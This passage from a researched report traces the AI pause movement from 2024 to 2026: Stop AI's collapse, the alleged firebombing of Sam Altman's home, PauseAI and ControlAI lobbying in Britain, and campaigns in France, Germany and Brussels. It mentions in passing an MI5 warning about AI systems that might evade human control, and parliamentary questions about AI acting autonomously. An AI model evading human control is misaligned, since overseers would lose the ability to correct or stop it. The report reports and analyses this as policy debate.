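By then Stop AI had almost fallen apart. In late November the group announced that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Goldman reported that the member was Kirchner and the colleague was Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. No court has tested these allegations. Stop AI said it had warned the police and the AI companies. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Nobody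 attacked the offices. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following summer.

PauseAI US responded that it had never worked with Stop AI. This is consistent with its February 2024 protest with Kirchner, which took place before Stop AI existed. Stop AI's break with its founders looks less complete. The group says it removed both men in 2025, but Reichstadter spoke at its press conference when the blockade case came to trial in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as its best-known current activist.

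### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors allege that he was carrying kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI executives and listed names and addresses (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He also faces a state charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

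Moreno-Gama had some contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI, but there is no evidence that he belonged to either. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. The server belonged to the international network, not to PauseAI US. None of his messages openly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. On Stop AI's forum, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

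These accounts come from organisations with an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him. PauseAI also disclosed that after the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as was routine for banned users, but stopped on realising that investigators might want them. Volunteering such an awkward detail makes the rest of its statement somewhat more believable.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people, aged 23 and 25, over a gunshot near Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear at the time whether they had been aiming at it. Nothing has connected them to a pause group.

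All the groups condemned the attack, but observers disagreed about whether the movement shared the blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the movement, told Goldman that young and anxious followers can turn to violence if respected figures keep telling them that extinction is near, even though nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can itself feed resentment.

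PauseAI went further and argued that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because it gives frightened people something useful to do and puts them among people who urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, argued the same. Moreno-Gama's history gives them little support. He found both groups, both enforced their rules against violent talk, and he allegedly attacked Altman's home anyway. His history also doesn't prove Weiss-Blatt right, since Moreno-Gama could have read the same predictions of extinction in a bestselling book or heard them from the heads of AI companies. A single case, involving a man with a reported psychosis, is poor evidence for any theory of how movements affect their members.

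The news came at a bad time for PauseAI US. Elmore was travelling to Washington for PauseCon when it broke, and when she landed she was asked about a man she had never heard of. The volunteers still went to Congress the following week.

### Fourteen days in jail

Stop AI kept protesting in San Francisco. Its members joined a march called Stop the AI Race in March 2026, but the group's main public event that year was the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former professor at City College of San Francisco who had helped blockade OpenAI. Several members had been arrested since 2024, and she was the first of them to stand trial in the city.

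Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Climate protesters have often tried it. Defendants usually struggle to show that the harm was imminent and that breaking the law would help prevent it, and a padlock could have delayed OpenAI's researchers by a few hours at most. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the most respected scientists to warn about AI, testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted Kaufmyn of all four misdemeanours. The judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech, Mishaan told Gazetteer SF for its article *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

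Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She was due to begin her jail term on 14 August. *Regain Your Humanity* (International Business Times UK, 2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest in its headline. She may be the first to serve a jail sentence for one, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail the previous December, accused of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

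Kaufmyn had hoped that the case would spread the group's message. When Stop AI held a press conference on the day the trial began, about 20 members came, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to send anyone. About 20 people also came to hear her sentence. By then Kaufmyn and her colleagues had started demonstrating outside City Hall instead of OpenAI because, she said, the politicians inside were "the ones that need to stop those companies". Elmore had concluded much the same in 2024, but she sent her lobbyist to Congress. San Francisco's supervisors can pass a resolution or refuse a building permit, but they cannot ban a technology, let alone impose the international ban that Stop AI wants.

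## The United Kingdom, mid-2024 to August 2026

Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI models. British campaigners could therefore hold ministers to this promise, while those lobbying Congress had no similar promise to cite. The promise fell well short of a pause, but a government bill on AI would have let MPs propose tougher rules and made ministers respond to them. Two years later, the government had still not introduced such a bill.

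At first PauseAI UK could do little about it. When political leaders met in Paris in February 2025 for the next AI summit, the group called on them to agree a pause treaty. Valentine Jones reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, did not attend the summit. PauseAI UK's protest that month was unusually small. Joseph Miller, the group's director, later said that he had been busy and that turnout always depends on how much work goes into organising.

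### A complaint that politicians could sign

In June 2025 about 60 PauseAI volunteers from around the world came to London for PauseCon, the network's first training conference. They practised organising and public speaking, and heard speakers including Connor Leahy. The conference also helped bring people to a protest at Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. Miller deliberately uses events this way, because people sign up more readily to hear a speaker than to join a demonstration. According to Foot, the organisers expected more than 100 people at the protest. One count put the crowd at about 75, while Transformer later put it at a few dozen. Some were probably visitors from abroad, since one protester who spoke to the local paper lobbies the US Congress.

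The protesters had a narrow complaint about Google's safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the company had promised to test its models before deploying them, to use independent testers where appropriate, and to disclose whether governments took part. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission two weeks later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google eventually published a short document that gave no details of outside testing. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, wanted to remind the company that people were watching "even if the politicians are letting things slide", according to the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

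Politicians could endorse this complaint without endorsing a pause. PauseAI UK volunteers emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when. TIME, which first reported the letter, counted 60 politicians among the signatories, as did Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. PauseAI UK's page lists 63, so a few may have signed late.

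Only 14 of the 63 were MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. Another 22 were peers or bishops, and 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which do not vote on Westminster bills. The 14 included all eight MPs from the Greens and Plaid Cymru (the Welsh nationalist party), and three from Labour, the only party that could pass a bill on its own.

Some people who worry about AI disliked the letter. One critic argued that Google had promised to report on its models but had not promised to do it by release day, that Meta and xAI behaved much worse, and that most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally. The letter's defenders replied that Google had also promised to disclose any government role in testing, and had not done so even when reporters asked. They had singled out DeepMind because it was the only frontier developer with its headquarters in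 Britain. They also noted that Google had admitted to TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, only after releasing it. The critic conceded that Google had not fully kept its commitments, but did not think these particular ones mattered much.

A couple of months later Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. Miller noted this in a review of the group's year for potential donors, but stopped short of claiming that the letter was the cause. The timing is the only evidence that it was. The signatories had asked Google to disclose who tested its models, not to give the institute early access, and journalists had been criticising the company since April. Google had also labelled the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", so it may have followed its usual procedure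 for the next model. It is unclear whether the institute had early access to Google's models before Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it did, Google was resuming its earlier practice. The letter probably made a second lapse more embarrassing for Google, but it is hard to give it more credit than that.

### Ninety minutes in Westminster Hall

In October PauseAI UK screened Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, in Parliament. It wanted politicians to see what a British AI bill might contain and how hard the companies would fight it. Miller's account of the year did not include the attendance. After a reader, apparently Trazzi himself, commented that one or two MPs would mean something different from dozens, Miller replied that two MPs, one peer and four or five staff had attended.

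The Westminster Hall debate on 10 December was a much bigger success. Westminster Hall is a second debating chamber for MPs, where a minister has to reply but MPs cannot vote on the subject. The motion was only that the House "has considered AI safety". Such a debate can put a minister's position on the record and give MPs a reason to read about a subject, but it cannot change the law or oblige the government to act.

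PauseAI UK, largely run by one person earlier that year, had proposed the debate, written a briefing for all MPs and drafted parts of some speeches. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had signed the letter to Hassabis, opened the debate and thanked Miller and his colleague Jonathan Bostock by name, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Mohamed quoted leading scientists on the risk of extinction, recommended PauseAI UK's briefing to the House and called for an AI bill.

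Twelve more backbenchers spoke for about three minutes each, mostly about other subjects, including chatbots that give children dangerous advice, faked pornography, scams and the copying of novels. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described the AI version of himself that his constituents had been able to talk to until he shut it down. Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru asked for a prohibition on superintelligence. He wanted it to be global, and urged Britain to bring the United States and China together as it had at Bletchley Park. Shockat Adam, another independent, wanted an AI bill but rejected PauseAI UK's main demand, saying of AI that the question was "not whether to halt its progression". Miller nonetheless believes that Adam's speech drew on the group's notes.

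Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, declined to speculate about legislation and said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital chatbot but does not address what campaigners for a pause fear a system might do before its release.

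Miller wrote that several MPs who signed the letter later spoke in the debate, but only two of the 14, Mohamed and Lake, appear in the transcript. The same reader asked how he knew that the debate had strengthened the group's position. Miller's best evidence was that Mohamed, an independent MP, had since asked the group for help with parliamentary questions and proposed one of its amendments to a government bill.

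### The King's Cross march

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK returned to King's Cross with Pull the Plug, a group called Assemble that promotes citizens' assemblies, and several others. They marched from OpenAI's office past Meta and DeepMind to Google. Transformer's estimate of about 300 people is probably the best available. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted 100 at the opening rally, which may be lower because some people joined late. *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account for Extinction Rebellion UK, describes marching with "thousands", but nothing supports that figure.

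Nobody knows how many of the 300 came for PauseAI. Miller first reported that the two main groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, had brought about 150 people each. He later called that a slight underestimate for PauseAI, since it had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people supported both. One marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Miller's estimate would mean that PauseAI UK had at least doubled its June crowd of about 75, while the marcher's would mean that it had not grown at all, which would badly weaken its claim that turnout doubles every seven months.

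To march together, both groups gave up some control over the message. PauseAI titled one invitation "AI Safety March". In another, it called the event "March Against the Machines" and put its own request under the heading "PauseAI's Demand". It wanted the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, meaning that the company would stop if all the others did and independent auditors checked. Hassabis had already said he would, so the organisers concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. The request is modest, because an executive can agree to it and carry on as before until everyone else stops. Not everyone at the march was making this request, but PauseAI (2026) told reporters in its press release that more than 300 people had marched to demand it.

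Pull the Plug shared its platform with people who predict that AI will cause human extinction, although many campaigners against present harms regard such predictions as free advertising for the industry. Each camp thought the other had dominated the speeches. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained of "AI hype" from the speakers. A marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone thought the speeches were mostly general complaints about big technology companies, with very little about extinction. One speaker, an academic who had won a lawsuit against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. A chant about sending "techbros" back to the basement started a long argument in PauseAI UK's group chat over whether the word was helpful.

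The day ended with a gathering modelled on a citizens' assembly, in which people discussed their fears around tables. Extinction came first on the long list in the final summary. One table reported that its members all agreed that they wanted to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. The participants had just been on a protest march and did not resemble the public, whereas a real citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot so that they do.

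The march brought PauseAI UK coverage in the Wall Street Journal and the Independent and a larger crowd than the group had ever gathered alone, but it did not show how many people the group could call on in an ordinary month. Miller told his critics that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 would reliably turn up when asked. In his plan for grassroots lobbying, he imagines 10,000 people, with 20 in each constituency to write to their MP and visit in person, whereas 100 volunteers would be about one for every six or seven constituencies.

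Miller guessed that he had a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society, or about 50% if he had ten employees. In his other scenario, a serious AI accident brings a million people onto the streets. The reader put the chance of that scenario working at 0.5%, by multiplying three guesses: a 50% chance that protests keep growing, a 10% chance of a big enough accident and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller rightly objected that the last two should not be treated as independent, because the public reaction to an accident would make a government response more likely. His own guess for the chance of an accident was nearer 30%.

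### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI lobbied Parliament more quietly. From December 2024, about three employees wrote to politicians they did not know to ask for a meeting, where they explained the risk of extinction and invited the politicians to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment discloses that its two writers belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI.

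The total had passed 100 in December 2025 (California Insider, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put it at "more than 125" at the end of July 2026. Recruitment may have slowed after the spring, or ControlAI may have stopped updating the figure.

The 125 signed a statement much milder than a call for a ban. It warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who fronts the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include heavy investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat. A supporter of ControlAI can therefore want Britain to build more AI. PauseAI UK had also found, with its letter to Hassabis, that more politicians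 sign a text when it requires less of them. At least 13 of the 63 politicians who signed that letter also back ControlAI, and several of them are named on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*.

The assessment describes ControlAI's campaign as one of the fastest in recent British politics, but that depends on which politicians are counted. Of the 125, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so the campaign won the support of about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in a year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which called for a law to cut carbon emissions, gathered 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years. Both campaigns began with a familiar subject, and the Big Ask had far more staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary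 motion, which commits them to little. About 46 MPs is still a good result for three people working on a subject few politicians had considered.

The Big Ask is also relevant to the dispute between those who brief politicians and those who organise constituents. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, so the meetings were a better way to collect them. But about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, which ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. Signatures are the start of a campaign for a law, and the emails may matter more later, when MPs have to decide whether to defy their party.

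ControlAI's supporters did use Parliament. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a short debate in the Lords by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When peers debated the subject again three weeks later, one recalled a precedent from embryo research (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Mary Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, so the rule was ready before anyone needed it. The comparison supports acting early, but British embryo laboratories were not competing with Chinese ones to build something both governments wanted.

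ControlAI had much less contact with ministers, who decide what the government puts into law. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, meeting them almost every day. They recorded about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, Google had 37 meetings, more than the 28 held with everyone from outside the industry combined. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and the count leaves out informal contact.

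### Amending someone else's bill

With no AI bill to improve, both groups turned to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. PauseAI UK suggested that organisations report cyberattacks that use AI in new ways to the AI Security Institute. It gave written evidence to the committee examining the bill, and Mohamed put forward the amendment. Lake did not, but he stayed in touch. Miller chose the idea because it would impose little burden. It would give the institute better information about attacks without slowing the training of any model.

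ControlAI was more ambitious. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed what the campaign called a "kill switch", with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in Britain in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm to life, national security or critical infrastructure. It would also require the minister to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

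The power would be useful against a dangerous system running in a British data centre, but not against one running in Texas, and it would apply only once something had gone badly wrong. Twelve MPs could not pass it without the government, which had a large majority, and by early May the Commons had not considered it. PauseAI UK had meanwhile started a separate campaign for a law on AI developers' liability, which Miller considered the most useful legislation Britain could realistically pass soon.

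### The bill that did not come

Ministers never formally dropped Labour's promise. In November 2025 one told the Lords that he could not confirm when a bill would come, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In the Westminster Hall debate a few weeks later, Spencer said the technology secretary had suggested there would be no general AI law before the next election. The chair of the Commons science committee had heard the technology secretary promise to legislate wherever she saw a need, without committing to a bill.

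By spring 2026, asking about the bill had become a routine way to embarrass the government. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that when an MP asked in May where the bill was, the minister answered that the government had delivered 75% of its plan for AI and economic growth. In a Lords debate in June, described in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, a speaker blamed the delay on a fear of impeding growth and asked when the government would at least begin a consultation.

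That explanation fits what ministers were doing. They were offering companies special zones for data centres and backing a "sovereign AI unit" with almost £500 million to build up AI in Britain. They could fear that a strict law would drive investors away. The public seems to have had different priorities. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* cites a representative survey in which about nine in ten people wanted AI developers to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gain and speed. But people can prefer safety in a survey without giving anything up, and there was little sign that many voters would punish Labour for the delay.

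Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet, which Berger welcomed. ControlAI had stopped waiting for the government to write a bill and drafted its own with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the work that leads up to it and have Britain begin negotiating an international agreement. That summer, Sobel argued that Britain should put AI safety on the agenda when it chaired the G20 group of large economies the following year. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

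## France, Germany and Brussels, mid-2024 to August 2026

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, while British campaigners were still waiting for an AI bill. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Campaigners in France, Germany and Brussels had to explain to politicians who had just negotiated the Act why it was not enough, while the French and German governments worried that it went too far.

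### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Developers who offer one in the EU must generally document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

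PauseAI's 2024 proposal would forbid training above the same threshold without a guarantee of safety. The Act lets the developer continue if it notifies the European Commission, tests the model, reduces the risks it finds, reports serious incidents and protects the model from theft. In August 2026 the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission could also make a developer withdraw a model from the European market.

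Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories have to assess the risk of losing control of a model, as well as risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is a kind of conditional pause, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its models meet them.

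The Commission mostly loosened other rules. In February 2025 it announced that it would drop a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, which was similar to the law PauseAI UK later campaigned for in Britain. That November, after France and Germany had pressed for a delay, it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for hiring and credit would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices would move to August 2028. The Commission kept the duties on the largest models. Pause campaigners therefore lost little directly, but they were asking for a much stricter law while Brussels was discussing how much of the existing one to postpone.

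### The Paris summit

The third international AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the French hosts had dropped the word "safety" from the name and that "action" meant the adoption of AI. President Emmanuel Macron told regional newspapers, "We should not be afraid of innovation," according to Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025). He announced €109 billion of investment that week. Coffey's *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures* reports that France was trying to establish itself as an AI powerhouse.

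In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments had already tried to replace binding rules for large AI models with codes of conduct. France has its own developer of such models, Mistral, which Macron regularly held up as proof that Europe could compete, so a campaigner asking him for a pause was asking him to stop a French company he championed.

PauseAI France, known in France as Pause IA, tried to put safety back on the agenda before the summit opened. In a document for possible partners, it described plans for a conference with talks, posters and a competition, and said it expected more than 200 people and at least ten partner organisations. Da Rui and Fournes say the group ran the largest French-speaking conference on AI safety to date. They probably mean this one, but they do not say how many people came.

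PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists worldwide protests planned for 18 cities in 16 countries, including 11 cities in continental Europe, with details for Zürich and Milan still missing. PauseAI complained that the summit's organisers had devoted time to work, culture and innovation but very little to safety. It asked delegates to work on treaties to rein in AI companies and on international bodies to enforce them. It did not ask them to agree to a pause at the summit, which was realistic because the hosts did not want to discuss extinction at all. In London, Baird and Miller were angrier. In *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, they accused the French government of having "caved to lobbying pressure" and asked the British government to be braver.

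PauseAI's *About Us* page describes the protest as larger than the group's earlier global protests but gives no turnout figure. A list of 18 cities shows that PauseAI had contacts in many countries, but it is little guide to turnout, because two protesters would be enough for a city to be listed.

The Paris summit went badly for the campaign. About 60 countries signed a declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the Europeans against regulating too much. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* criticised the turn towards deregulation and the flurry of investment announcements. PauseAI had originally planned for governments to negotiate a pause at a summit like this one, but after Paris it was hard to identify a summit where that might happen.

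### Other French critics

PauseAI competed with other opponents of AI in Paris. Hiatus, a coalition of French civil society organisations, published its founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), eleven days before the summit. The coalition intends to resist the mass deployment of AI and, according to heise online's *France*, wants drastic limits on its use so that human, social and environmental rights come first. An op-ed in Le Monde (2025) argued that AI was taking skills away from workers in fields from farming to the arts and giving managers more control over them. It also accused French and European politicians of encouraging the rush into AI, and gave the AI Act as an example.

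Hiatus and PauseAI France agree that French policy is heading the wrong way but disagree about AI itself. Hiatus treats talk of a revolutionary technology as the latest in half a century of promises about computers. PauseAI France believes much of that talk and is frightened by it. Hiatus would restrict the tools that offices and hospitals already use, whereas a pause would leave those tools alone and stop development of the next generation. Pull the Plug and PauseAI UK had a similar disagreement but marched together. There is no sign that Hiatus and PauseAI France did the same.

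Both could claim some public support. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports a poll that the French AI safety centre commissioned from OpinionWay. Only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Respondents preferred AI that puts safety, rights and ethics first to AI that puts performance and innovation first, by 62% to 21%.

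That is a striking rejection of the government's policy but weaker evidence for a pause, because the 42% includes people who want AI to slow down without stopping. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause*, an essay on whether a pause is feasible, claims that nearly 70% of the public supports one, without naming a country. The French figure is far lower, even counting people who only want a slowdown. Perhaps respondents are more moderate when a pollster offers them a choice of speeds. CeSIA also stresses that distrust of the AI race crosses party lines. This makes a non-partisan campaign easier to run, though it also means no party has much to fear from its rivals on the subject.

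### Mayors, jobs and the G7

Maxime Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years working full-time and unpaid, mostly on building PauseAI France. He left to run PauseAI Global in December 2025. According to da Rui and Fournes, by summer 2026 the French group had more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and had launched ten local groups since he left. That is a very small membership for a country of 68 million, but paying a subscription takes more commitment than joining a chat server. PauseAI France was also the first national group able to support itself.

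Before the municipal elections of March 2026, the group asked candidates to sign pledges on AI safety. Mayors cannot stop anyone from training a model, but French local politicians have unusual influence over national ones. Municipal councils choose most of the electors who elect the Senate, and presidential candidates need the signatures of 500 elected officials, many of whom are mayors. A mayor who has signed a pledge might raise AI safety when a candidate asks for a signature before the 2027 presidential election. Da Rui and Fournes report that the campaign drew national press coverage, but do not say how many candidates signed.

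The French group put more work into a campaign about jobs, which PauseAI ran in several countries under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job". Organisers wanted to start with a worry that people already had and lead them to concern about extinction. The feasibility essay had predicted that mass unemployment could win over people who did not yet take a pause seriously. In France the campaign included demonstrations in three cities at once, a survey that Le Monde reported, an opinion piece in the magazine Le Nouvel Obs and more than seventy personal testimonies. Six other organisations joined in, and supporters sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails.

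Those figures come from a fundraising appeal, and the most impressive of them concern publicity. A thousand emails is a respectable number for a group with a hundred members, but it would be fewer than two for each of the 577 deputies in the National Assembly even if supporters had written only to them. It is also unclear how many people who first worried about jobs came to worry about extinction. Someone who fears for a translator's income could reasonably want retraining, a tax on AI companies or a ban on replacing staff, none of which requires a pause. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the same appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

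In June 2026 France hosted the summit of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, at Evian. The founders and chief executives of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended a working session, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first. PauseAI France ran a campaign around the event and turned it into a kit for other national groups to reuse. The campaign wants governments and companies to agree to stop together, and the summit brought together many of the key ones, though China is not a G7 member. There is no sign that anyone at the summit discussed a pause.

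The French campaigners also had to explain why France mattered. The feasibility essay, which appears to date from about 2024, suggests that a pause in the United States alone, or even just in California, might be enough for a while, because China and everyone else were "considerably" behind. If so, French voters would have little influence. The essay's section on human cloning offers a better argument for national campaigns. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against cloning, and about 60 countries still banned it over the next two decades, so many separate national laws can add up to something like a treaty. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that hardly anyone was making money from cloning people. Fournes, writing with da Rui in 2026, accepted that the commercial and political incentives behind AI are much stronger.

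### Professors before crowds

German volunteers who attended PauseAI's London training conference in June 2025 went on to organise a statement, signed by 152 professors, that called on their government to support red lines, meaning limits that no AI developer or user may cross. A newsletter from the weekly Die Zeit and several online publications covered the statement, and national radio mentioned it. According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI Germany has also briefed more than 40 of the 630 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on the risk of extinction.

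The professors' support probably helped most with people who had never heard of PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes do not say what subjects the signatories teach, though a computer scientist's signature is better evidence of the danger than a historian's. Someone could also support red lines without supporting a pause, if they wanted a ban on AI that copies itself or helps to make weapons but were content for companies to train larger models that do neither.

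PauseAI Germany describes its aim more fully in the public register where organisations that lobby the Bundestag or the federal government generally have to enter their demands. The group calls for an international legal ban on developing superintelligence in its January entry, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (Lobbyregister, 2026), with the same conditions for lifting the ban as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. It also wants the licensing agency that PauseAI proposes, and asks Germany to argue for all these demands in the EU and the United Nations. The entry still contained the same demands in August (Lobbyregister, 2026).

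The headline demand is probably easier to put to members of parliament than PauseAI's older proposal, because they do not have to oppose products their constituents already use. But a licensing agency could still block a training run long before anyone built a superintelligence, so the practical difference between the two proposals would depend on where governments set the threshold.

German volunteers did take part in the street protests of May 2024, and Berlin was on the list of protest cities for the Paris summit. They probably turned to experts and legislators for practical reasons. No frontier AI company has its headquarters in Germany, so there is no equivalent of OpenAI's offices to protest outside. A few volunteers can write to several hundred professors in the time it takes to organise one small demonstration, and journalists are more likely to report on the professors. The Bundestag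 also suits this approach. Its members usually vote with their party, and each party relies on a few specialists for its position on a technical subject, so one good meeting with the right specialist may achieve more than many letters to other people.

The approach fits badly with PauseAI's theory that briefings achieve little without pressure from voters, although Benjamin Schmidt, co-lead of PauseAI Germany, contributed to the article that sets out the theory. If the theory is right, most of the 40 briefings will have achieved nothing yet. The German group seems to agree, because it has also been building local groups. A full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people hand out leaflets and run their first event, and then brings them into a monthly call with the other groups. The national group tries to make sure that each local group would survive if its leader left.

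The AfD, the far-right party that leads the opposition in Germany, also raised the subject. Deutscher Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (2025) records the government's July 2025 answers to the party's written questions about AI systems that act autonomously in worrying ways. Nothing connects the questions to PauseAI, but the other parties refuse to work with the AfD and could become wary of a cause that it had adopted first.

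ControlAI had barely started in Germany. It lists one supporter on its German campaign page, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves, compared with more than 125 for its British campaign. The German statement calls at one point for Canada to negotiate an international agreement, presumably because someone copied the text from the Canadian campaign. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, responded to the Paris summit by urging Germany to enable more innovation, heise online reported.

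### Eight members of the European Parliament

PauseAI held its second training conference in Brussels in February 2026. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who had attended the one in London, proposed and paid for it. About eighty people from fifteen countries spent two days in workshops, and on the final day they went to a public conference that Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European Parliament, hosted inside the Parliament. PauseAI UK, which organised the event for PauseAI Global, lists among the speakers Stuart Russell; Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament; and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament.

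Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended, along with aides and journalists. If the eight include Kolář, Negrescu and Benifei, only about five other members came. Still, the event went better than PauseAI UK's film screening in Westminster four months earlier, which two MPs attended. The panellists came from four political families, and no politician as important to the AI Act as Benifei had spoken at a PauseAI event before.

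It is less clear what he said, because the organisers' accounts differ. PauseAI UK says he argued that the code of practice could extend to internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that made it. Da Rui and Fournes write that he suggested extending the code towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain levels of capability. The first proposal would mainly add supervision. The second is much closer to a pause, because a developer whose model became capable enough would have to stop development until it met some condition.

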